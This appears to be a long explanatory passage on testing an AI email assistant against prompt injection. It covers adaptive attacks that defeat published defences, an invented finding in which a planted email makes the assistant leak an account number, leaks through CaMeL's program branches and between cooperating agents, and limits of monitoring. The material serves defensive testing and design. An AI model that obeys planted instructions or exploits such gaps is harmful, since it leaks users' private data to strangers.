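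What a tool is connected to matters more than which tool the developer chooses. A tool connected only to the email assistant's model tests only the model, even if the report names the product. Promptfoo's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, tested a model. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the jailbreak success rate rose from a baseline of 4.3% to 78.5% in conversations of several messages. To test whether an attacker can steal mail through the assistant, the developer would have to let the tool plant messages and read the attacker's test mailbox.

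### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

A **static** attack uses texts written in advance, while an **adaptive** attack is designed or adjusted against the particular defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded about 90% of the time or more against ten of the defences, and 71% of the time against a filter called PIGuard. They also bypassed the twelfth, Data Sentinel, but that result was scored by a different measure.

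Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Static attacks on them succeeded in as few as 1% of cases, while the adaptive search succeeded in over 95%. Repeating the user's request does nothing to stop one successful method, which presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted.

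MELON, another of the 12, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, planted text probably caused them. The search succeeded in 76% of cases on one model without any information about MELON. Given a full description of MELON, it found texts that took effect only in the first run, and the rate rose to 95%.

The table gives some results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. Each attack rate is the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded. For the adaptive search, a case counts as a success if any of up to 800 queries worked.

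| Model and defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
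| MetaSecAlign 70B, Spotlighting | 68% | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini, none | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 76% | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

The GPT-5 Mini results show why a static test is inadequate. The static attack never worked on the model, so it would have appeared perfectly secure with any defence or with none. Nasr and colleagues write that prompt-based defences gave no improvement over an undefended model, but Spotlighting seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini, at least within 800 queries. They expect that more queries would overcome it, but they did not test this.

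The study also left out defences in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any outside text. These defences suit fewer tasks, but most of the chosen attacks could not have worked against them, because planted text can't add steps to a plan already fixed. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on prompts, training and filters, but it provides little evidence about permissions enforced by ordinary software.

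### What large resources mean for product risk

Nasr and colleagues' results are relevant to an ordinary product, even though they assume plentiful computing power, because the query counts in the table are small. An attacker who can send the email assistant 150 requests a day from three accounts, as in the earlier example, could make 14 attempts in a morning and 800 in under six days.

Other advantages would be harder to obtain. A strong model wrote the attacks, and the search received detailed feedback on what the agent had done. When the target had a filter, the search also received the filter's confidence score, which a developer has no reason to show users. A developer can withhold such details, limit how fast a new account can send messages, and watch for accounts that send themselves many versions of one message.

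The 99% is the share of cases in which the search found at least one text that worked, not the share of hostile emails that would succeed. A stranger may get only one or two messages to the victim, and a text that worked in a practice mailbox may fail in a mailbox with different messages. Still, the result shows that someone who can practise will probably find a working text, so the developer shouldn't give the assistant wider permissions because it has such a defence.

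### More attacks found, weaker defence

Developers also use successful attacks to train a model to resist them. In an experiment that He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *PIPETTE*, tools that found more attacks usually didn't produce better defences. Help Net Security reported the experiment in November 2026 in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

The researchers ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against small models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attack texts, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained copies of the model on each collection, attacked them with three methods not used in the training, and recorded the worst of the three results on 40 new tasks. They repeated this with a Llama model, and used two kinds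 of training. Reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, while supervised training had it copy recorded correct actions.

| Model and training | Hijacked after RL-Hammer training | Hijacked after PISmith training | Ordinary tasks completed (RL-Hammer / PISmith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 55% / 61% |
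| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 (25.0%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 30% / 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 8 of 40 (20.0%) | 15% / 16% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 49% / 54% |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but two of those differences were only one task and two tasks. Even the gap between 19 and 11 could be luck, since a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten if the two collections were equally good and the results independent. Help Net Security adds that the 40 tasks were known weak spots, which simple attacks had already broken on an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages are not estimates for ordinary use.

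The proposed explanation is still plausible. An attacker rewarded for each success can keep earning rewards with one method that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, without finding a second. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper had already reported that its attacker could satisfy such measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The agent may therefore train on thousands of versions of a few methods.

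He and colleagues therefore built an attacker that earns an extra reward of

success × (1 − E)

where success is 1 or 0, and E runs from 0 to 1 according to how fully the methods already found explain the new attack. Another copy of a known trick earns almost nothing extra. This attacker found even more successful texts than PISmith, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and training on them gave the lowest worst-case rate in all four settings. A large collection is therefore not harmful in itself. But a language model grades E, and according to Help Net Security the researchers have not checked its grades against human judgement. Nor do they claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the gap.

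Other teams have seen the same problem. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. It also cites a study in which adding attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar type of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. *AutoPI* recommends reporting the range of techniques alongside the success rate. But studies categorize techniques differently, so "twelve techniques" in one report may cover less than "six" in another. The testers of the email assistant should therefore list their techniques by name.

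### Success over many tries

If every try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, this gives the 63% mentioned earlier for 100 tries and about 95% for 300.

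The same reasoning applies when every try fails. If the true success rate were 1%, 300 independent tries would all fail only about 5% of the time, so after 300 failures testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For n failures and no successes, the exact 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

Tries on a real product are rarely independent, even when the attacker doesn't adapt, so the average success rate per try doesn't show how many test cases an attacker will break with repeated tries. Suppose an attack works every time on one of 100 test cases and never on the others. The average is 1% per try, but after 100 tries on each case the attacker has still broken only one. If the attack instead had a 1% chance on each try at every case, the average would be the same, but the attacker would break about 63 cases.

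Published results show the same effect. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The measured rates were probably lower because some cases were much harder than others, so repeated attempts on them achieved little.

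The test plan for the email assistant had 288 cases with five runs each. If the attacks fail in all 1,440 runs, dividing 3 by 1,440 gives an upper limit of 0.2% on the attack success rate, but the five runs of each case are not independent. Dividing 3 by the 288 cases is safer and gives about 1%. This limit still assumes that the cases are a fair sample of what attackers would try.

Neither formula holds for adaptive attacks, because each attempt uses what earlier ones revealed, so p changes. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel, their program at first got uniformly low scores, then found a few texts that partly worked and improved rapidly. A tester who stopped during the early failures and applied the 3/n rule would have reported a reassuringly low upper limit on p shortly before the defence failed.

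Reports on adaptive attacks are better when they give the share of test cases broken after one, ten and 100 tries, along with the attacker, its budget and the feedback it received. If the share stops rising, the attacker may just have run out of new attacks to try. A fresh run or a different attacker can help check this.

Success rates from competitions are also hard to compare because participants' skill and effort vary so much. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with a filter called PromptGuard, compared with 9.3% without it. The filter probably didn't make the model easier to attack. Different people may have attempted the two versions, or practised on one before the other. Whether anybody succeeded, and how many attempts that took, is more informative.

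### Severity

A success rate counts every success equally, no matter how much harm it does. In several examples that Nasr and colleagues publish, the attacker's goal was to make the agent email a friendly greeting to a stranger. That proves the attacker can control the agent's mail tool, which is serious, but the greeting harms nobody. In another test case, success might mean the agent leaked a security code.

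Suppose one version of the email assistant fails in 20 of the 288 cases, each time by repeating an unwanted link in a summary. Another version fails in four, each time by forwarding private mail. Attacks succeed less often against the second version (1.4% against 6.9%), but it is almost certainly the worse product. The testers should therefore report results separately for each severity grade they defined before the test, starting with the worst.

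Testers should also record who can carry out the attack and how many people it could reach. A flaw that requires the victim's password matters less than one that any stranger can exploit by email. If an attacker can send the same message to every customer, even a low success rate could produce many victims. With 50,000 customers, a success rate of 0.1% would mean 50 victims.

### Errors by automated judges

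Nobody can read every result of a large automated test, so testers often use a model to judge which attacks succeeded. When real successes are rare, false alarms can outnumber them, as in the earlier example of account monitoring. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 2% of failed attacks as successes. If 1,000 runs include ten real successes, the judge will flag about nine of them and about 20 failures. The measured success rate will be 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate of 1%.

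Testers who know both error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, (2.9 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2) gives about 1%. A person has to check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged runs to estimate the judge's error rates. The correction is fragile when the share of runs flagged is close to the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate were 2.9% rather than 2%, there might have been no successful attacks.

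An automated attacker makes this worse because it keeps whatever scores well, including texts that the judge wrongly counts as successes. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, a defence based on training, their program raised its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. They checked all their successful attacks by hand. In the competition, software inspected the outcome, but they still needed people to settle appeals because the software was sometimes wrong.

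Where possible, testers should measure the outcome directly, as with the invented account number. Even that check can miss the number if the assistant writes it in words or splits it between two messages. A model is still useful for judging what software can't check, such as whether a summary is misleading.

### Useful work lost to a defence

Every attack rate should be reported with a measure of useful work, as in AgentDojo, taken from the same version of the product with the same settings. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, adding PIGuard to Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced the adaptive attack success rate from 100% to 71%, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%. A developer who added it would lose nearly half of the agent's useful work, and attackers would still usually succeed.

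Training can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. In He and colleagues' experiment, the original Llama model completed 40% of them, but only about 16% after supervised training on either collection. Some of the trained model's apparent resistance to attacks may therefore be incapacity, as with the weak agents described earlier. The same problem complicates the comparison on Qwen3-4B, where the version with the lower attack rate after reinforcement learning (27.5% versus 47.5%) also completed fewer ordinary tasks.

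The complete PIPETTE method tries to avoid this loop by training the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. Training also gives credit to individual words in the agent's reasoning and actions, whereas standard methods score only the final outcome. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62% before training. Adaptive attacks still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak spots, depending on the model. The attacking program used a model of only 4 billion parameters, so a stronger attacker might do better.

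Readers should also check how a paper defines "utility under attack". AgentDojo counts only cases in which the agent finished the user's task without obeying the attacker, while He et al. also count those in which it did both. Under He et al.'s definition, one rival defence scored 92.5% for utility even though attackers succeeded in 30% of cases. The most useful figure for judging the email assistant is the share of attacked requests that it completes safely.

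### Reading a developer's published rates

Developers increasingly publish prompt-injection results in system cards, which describe a model's tests at release. VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only Anthropic published attack success rates by number of attempts and with safeguards both on and off. Even detailed figures are easy to misread, including those in Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.

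Its headline figure is 2.0%. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the passage:

- **Attacker and tries.** The attacks come from a Gray Swan benchmark, and 2.0% is the success rate within 15 attempts. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.8, had a rate of 5.5% on the same measure.
- **Comparison with other developers.** OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts and 3.1% with one. Setting Sol's 3.1% beside Opus 5's 2.0% would hide most of the difference. If every try on Sol had an independent 3.1% chance, the rate after 15 would be about 38%, so here too some cases must have been much harder than others.
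- **Product or model.** The benchmark puts models from several companies through the same test. It therefore helps in choosing a model, but the result doesn't include the email assistant's retrieval, tools or display.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on a browser agent in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were an independent random sample, this result would put the attack success rate below about 2.3% with 95% confidence. But the scenarios were chosen, so this limit doesn't directly apply to the web pages users will visit. It also doesn't rule out a successful attack that uses a new method.

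Attack success rates can also depend on whether the developer's safeguards were on. According to VentureBeat, the card for Opus 4.8 reports that Shade, an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan, succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts on the model as a coding agent without safeguards and 2.09% with them. In a browser, the rate without safeguards was about 31%. A company that builds an email assistant on the model may not get the safeguards Anthropic uses in its own products, so it should start from the figures without them and from the test that most resembles its product. For an assistant that opens links, the browser test is closer than the coding test.

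Instructions can also make a difference. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that the same model handled harmful requests better on Claude.ai, where its instructions include safety rules, than through the API without such instructions. That result concerns misuse by the user, not injection.

Anthropic's newer *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, says that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports. It also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions, and that the tests of its behaviour as an agent ran without the additional safeguards used in production. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The safeguards differ mainly in biology and cybersecurity, so the differences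 may not affect an email assistant, but a buyer still needs to know which version a published rate describes.

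## Reporting, repairing and retesting

The email assistant's engineers can't work out what to repair from a success rate alone. They need to know which version failed, what the testers did and which parts let the attack through. Whoever checks the repair will need the same details to rerun the test.

### What a finding should contain

The headings that Microsoft's red team uses to describe an attack also suit a written finding, once results have replaced the guesses made during planning. Bullwinkel and colleagues present their case studies in this form. A developer also needs the date, the success rate and a proposed repair. Here is an invented finding for the email assistant:

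| Item | Finding 7: a stranger's email can make the assistant send out private data |
|---|---|
| Configuration and date | Sandbox copy of version 4.2, 10–12 November 2026. An attached file records the model version, system instructions and filter settings. The assistant could send mail without approval, which is the default for new customers. |
| Attacker's access | The attacker can email the user and practise on an ordinary account. The developer gave the testers the system instructions, which an outsider would have to extract. |
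| Steps | Put an invented account number in a test mailbox. From an outside address, send a plausible message about a meeting that also asks for the number. Ask the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, then check the outside mailbox. A restricted file holds the exact wording. |
| Success rate | The number arrived in 9 of 60 attempts (15%). With three attempts per test case, it arrived at least once in 6 of 20 cases (30%). It never arrived in 60 control attempts without the planted request. |
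| Impact | Highest severity grade: private data reaches a stranger without approval. The flaw affects every customer who keeps the default setting. |
| Failed components | The input classifier passed the message, the model followed it, and the mail tool accepted an address that the user had never written to. |
| Proposed repair | Software outside the model holds any email to a new address until the user approves it. |
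| Not tested | Whether the live spam filter stops the message, and whether staff notice the outgoing mail. |

The control attempts make it unlikely that an ordinary retrieval fault was the cause. The rate per test case is a rough estimate because 20 cases give a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 52%. The list of failed components affects who acts on the finding. If the testers had written only that the model is vulnerable to prompt injection, the developer might have forwarded the report to the model's supplier and left the mail tool unchanged.

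The repair that testers suggest is only a proposal, because they may not know what else it would break. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams develop the repairs.

Findings about users who mean no harm can be reported in the same form, although the rate may depend on human judgement. To look for gender bias, Microsoft's testers asked an image generator for people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without specifying their genders. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. Such a finding should include the labelling rules so that a later team can apply them the same way.

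### Flaws that nobody can patch

Updating FFmpeg removed the flaw in Microsoft's video application because the fault was in specific lines of code. A model has no equivalent lines to correct, because its tendency to follow planted instructions comes from the same weights as its useful behaviour. The supplier can train the model on the email from Finding 7 and make that failure rarer, but a differently worded email may still work. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental evidence that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it.

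Conventional security has a few problems like this too. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which internet networks use to exchange routes. The protocol is insecure but too entrenched to replace. Engineers patch the known exploits, make attacks harder and add other layers of defence.

Sinha and colleagues propose recording an unpatchable flaw as a class, and each specific attack that uses it as a separate vulnerability. Software security already does this with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists kinds of weakness, and CVE numbers, which each identify one flaw in one product. Bullwinkel and colleagues could label the video application's weakness CWE-918, the entry for server-side request forgery. For flaws in models, they used phrases such as "Insufficient LLM safety training", which are harder to match with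 another team's records.

For the email assistant, the class would be "the model follows instructions in retrieved mail", and it would stay open as long as the product uses such a model. Finding 7 is an instance, which the developer can close once the mail tool holds messages to new addresses. If the assistant later leaks data through an image, that is a new instance of the same class. Several instances would suggest that the developer should change the design instead of patching each one. However, staff may learn to ignore an entry that never closes, so somebody should own it and keep a list of the safeguards that contain the problem.

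### Retraining, filters and user approval

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) compares repairs by what they can guarantee. Retraining offers no guarantee. With a filter, the attacker must get past a second program as well as the model, but the adaptive attacks on 12 published defences confirmed that filters offer no guarantee either. Both are still worth using if they reduce the number of attacks that reach the other safeguards.

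User approval can stop any action that the user recognises as wrong. It suits an email assistant fairly well because users expect the actions they requested and can review them fairly easily on a desktop screen. Reviewing them by voice is much harder, and tired users may approve anything. Even an attentive user can miss private data that the assistant has encoded in a reply using invisible characters.

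Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise against letting an assistant email coworkers without approval. Exempting internal mail would keep data inside the company, but a planted message could still get the assistant to ask a coworker to approve a payment or ignore a security alert. The repair proposed in Finding 7 has a similar gap, because it holds only mail to new addresses.

### Six designs that restrict untrusted text

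The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker and to limit the consequences. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Design | How it works | What a hostile message can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns the user's request into one of a fixed set of commands and never sees the results. | It can't influence the model, but the assistant can't summarise mail either. |
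| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any mail, and software holds it to the list. | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email. |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each message and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Code or another model combines the answers. | Get itself put in the wrong category. |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never reads mail. Another reads mail but has no tools. | Falsify what the second model returns. |
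| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the mail-reading model. | Change the values that the program handles. |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's own words before the model writes its final answer. | Act through retrieved text, since this design is mainly for hostile prompts from users. |

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to a manager. With a fixed plan, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to the manager's address. A planted calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change what the email says. Some requests need a more flexible plan. If the user asks the assistant to tell "my regular collaborators" about a holiday, the assistant must work out who they are from recent mail and meetings, and an attacker who has sent enough invitations might be included.

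In Willison's dual LLM design, the mail-reading model might find an address in a message and store it in a variable. The planning model sees only the variable's name. When it calls the mail tool, ordinary software fills in the address, so the planning model never reads text that an attacker could have written.

This protects the choice of actions but not the content of a reply. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which a planted instruction gets the mail-reading model to quote private notes in its answer. Sending that answer was already part of the plan, so the notes go out without the attacker adding an action.

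### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to close this gap by tracking data as well as fixing the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that extends it, describes the parts. They work in this order:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The planning model doesn't see what they return.
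3. When the program needs to make sense of untrusted text, a quarantined model reads it and returns a value, such as a date.
4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies it.

In Finding 7, the user asked only for a summary, so the program would contain no call to the mail tool, and the planted message could not add one. If the user had asked for a reply to the stranger, the program would contain such a call, but the policy would block the reply because the account number's tag would show that the stranger is not allowed to read it.

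### How much useful work CaMeL loses

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with "comparable task performance". Later tests have found larger drops in performance.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. These tests fixed the plan but left the policies in the last step switched off. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching these policies on halves the useful work CaMeL does on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

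The worst result comes from *SecureClaw* (2026), which reran CaMeL on the original AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the paper's own rival defence, completed 59. SecureClaw's developers had an interest in the comparison, and they ran CaMeL through an adapter, which could have lowered CaMeL's score if it fitted badly. The three tests used different tasks and settings, so they don't give a single figure for how much CaMeL reduces task completion. They suggest that a developer should measure the reduction on its own product before relying on the word "comparable".

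Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a result showed that another step was needed, the agent could not add it. In some cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program carried on. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers added it to the tool descriptions.

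Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant with fixed plans to remain useful for most tasks, because strangers' messages should rarely decide which actions it takes, but they didn't measure this. It seems right for "send my schedule to my manager" but not for "deal with this morning's mail", where the necessary actions depend on what the messages ask for. A developer could use fixed plans for requests like the first and, for requests like the second, have the assistant propose actions for the user to approve.

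The security benefit is also hard to measure with the strongest models. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, individual CaMeL protection lowered the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2% of test cases. But GPT-5.5's rate was zero even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks might still work on it. For a product built on such a model, the case for CaMeL depends more on the reasoning behind the design than on a measured improvement.

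### What CaMeL leaves exposed

CaMeL doesn't stop a planted message from putting false information, such as the wrong bank details, into a summary. Private data can also leak through the program's choices. For example, the program might send the competitor one of two stock replies, depending on whether the quarantined model answers yes or no. A planted instruction could make the model answer yes only when the user's private offer is above a certain figure. Neither reply contains the offer, but the competitor can tell from the reply whether the offer is above that figure. Ten such answers could pick out one of 1,024 possible offers. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives a formal example of this leak in a system whose tags track data but not which branch the program takes.

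According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL blocks the simplest version of this attack but misses another. When a program changes a variable because of secret data, CaMeL's interpreter marks the variable as secret. If the secret data instead leads the program to skip the change, the variable stays marked as public, even though its unchanged value reveals which choice the program made. They also found a leak in the code that reruns failed programs. Each time a policy blocks a run, the failure can reveal one yes-or-no fact, and repeated runs can reveal a whole secret.

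Their alternative tracks these choices and comes with machine-checked proofs. An agent built on it resisted the attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It did about as much useful work as CaMeL did when run without its policies. This is encouraging, but banking is only one of AgentDojo's four settings.

An agent that works from screenshots has a further weakness because the quarantined model must interpret the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents, and the resulting system uses 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Fake cookie banners and manipulated pixels could still mislead the version with the strongest additional checks.

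CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent notifications, and a coordinating agent gave both of them instructions. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack. An instruction planted in the database passed through the first two steps as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it planned an extra step and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

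Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, so testing the agents one at a time would have missed the flaw. The researchers repaired it by passing instructions and data between agents separately. After the repair, no attack in their benchmark succeeded, but the share of AssetOpsBench tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

### Repeated cycles of attack and repair

Because no repair covers everything, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend "break-fix" cycles, in which a red team attacks, developers repair what it found, and the team attacks again. Microsoft used these cycles in the safety training of Phi-3, its 2024 family of small language models, to address many kinds of harm. Developers can't make attacks impossible, so they aim to make them cost more than they earn. A repair can also introduce a new risk, so Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that "purple teaming", in which attack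 and defence continue side by side, may work better than a single round of red teaming.

For Finding 7, the retest should start with the original 20 cases. If none succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is still about 14%, so the testers need many more cases before they can claim the attack has become rare. They should then attack the repair. For example, a planted message could ask the assistant to send the number to a colleague who has an automatic forwarding rule, or to add the attacker to the user's contacts first. Finally, they should check how the repair affects ordinary work, such as how many honest replies now wait for approval.

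Keeping some attacks hidden from the engineers also helps. If they tune a filter on every known hostile message, a good score on those messages is weak evidence that the filter will catch new ones.

### Changes that should trigger a retest

A product can change without a new release. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists causes of such changes, including supplier updates, new settings and a refreshed search index. Most of the triggers below follow from that list.

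| Change | What to test again on the email assistant |
|---|---|
| New model version, or an unannounced change by the supplier | The full set, including attacks that failed before |
| New system instructions or filter settings | Planted messages, harmful requests and ordinary tasks |
| New search index or source of documents | Which outside text reaches the model, and whether one user can retrieve another's mail |
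| New tool or wider permission | Every combination of tools that includes it |
| Updated software library or outside tool server | Known vulnerabilities, and whether the tool does only what the model asked |
| User feedback that automatically alters the product's behaviour | Whether a group of accounts can teach it to accept a forbidden action |
| New language or group of users | Refusals, planted messages and honest mistakes in that setting |
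| A real incident or a newly published attack | That attack and several variations |

Adding a language doesn't always make a product less safe. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, yet their refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that languages with less training data need further study. The developer can run a small fixed set of tests every night to catch unannounced changes, and order a larger retest when the results shift.

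### Disclosure, bounties and legal protection

The developer can repair its own mail tool, but other products may use the same model, so the supplier needs to know about the model's part in Finding 7. Reporting a flaw to one company may not be enough. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a method of extracting training data. OpenAI patched the vulnerability, but Google later released models that also had it.

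Security researchers usually give a company time to release a patch before they publish. When a flaw can't be patched, Sinha and colleagues expect longer delays and coordination among more organisations, especially for models with public weights. Researchers could describe the class of flaw early so that developers can restrict their tools, but withhold the wording of any working attack.

Bug bounties bring in reports from people the developer would never have hired. For a language model product, the rules need to state whether a new wording of a known attack earns a payment. Otherwise the developer may pay for hundreds of versions of the same attack. Paying more for a new class of flaw, or for an attack that defeats a repaired component, would encourage people to test the areas the developer knows least about.

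Researchers who work without an invitation may lose their accounts or face legal threats. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue people, or suspend their accounts, for testing in good faith and following disclosure rules. Because criminals could claim to be researchers, it also proposes that independent bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers, or that suspended researchers get an independent appeal. Each promise binds only the company that makes it, so someone testing the email assistant would need one from the developer and another from the model's supplier. Neither would permit reading a real customer's mail.

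### Legal duties for models and for products

Under European law, duties to test can differ between models and products. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing of those models. This duty has applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply.

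The Act's main security requirement for products is in Article 15. It requires systems classed as high-risk, such as some used in recruitment, to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. These rules don't yet apply, and an ordinary email assistant would probably not be classed as high-risk.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that handle personal data to test their security measures regularly, where the risk warrants it. The regulation doesn't mention red teaming, but a company whose assistant reads private mail would struggle to justify leaving out tests with messages planted to manipulate the assistant. The model supplier's tests don't fulfil this duty, because they don't cover the product's mailbox permissions.

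### Whether red teaming is only for show

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* that exercises called red teaming differed in their purpose, what they tested, who did the testing and what happened to the results. They argue that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to security theatre, meaning measures that look protective but achieve little.

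The criticism is fair when a company announces that experts have tested its product but doesn't state what they attacked or what it changed afterwards. It is weaker against a test that produces findings like the one above, even if the company keeps them private. Feffer and colleagues themselves accept that companies may use red teaming effectively behind closed doors. Three of those five researchers helped write the later paper by Sinha and colleagues on making the practice more rigorous.

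A developer can keep red teaming from being just for show by writing down, before the test, which results would delay the release. If no result would, the test can't affect the release decision. Outsiders can ask for that list and for the number of serious findings still unresolved at release.

### Whether live monitoring should come first

Zhang and colleagues instead criticize red teaming for falling behind attacks that appear while the product is running, because it happens at intervals and covers only the attackers its planners imagined. They argue that filters don't solve this problem, because each one checks a single input, output or sequence of actions and can miss an attack spread across several parts. They want developers to treat successful attacks as a normal part of operation and to monitor the whole product for them.

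For the email assistant, the monitor would record where each retrieved message came from, what the model put into each tool call and whether the user approved the call. It could also measure how quickly users cancel the assistant's actions, since a run of quick cancellations may mean something is wrong. After an alert, staff could trace the action back to the message that caused it, disable the mail tool and look for other victims.

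Periodic tests do fall behind, but monitoring has some of the same weakness. Many of the signs that Zhang and colleagues propose are patterns somebody has already thought of, and they say that the collection needs continual expansion, "akin to continuous red-teaming". They also acknowledge that harmless instructions can look like attacks, that inspecting text with a model slows the product, and that suppliers of closed models hide much of what a monitor would need. Their position paper reports no measured detection rate and leaves out ordinary software flaws. An alert may also come after private figures have been emailed to a stranger, when nobody can recall them.

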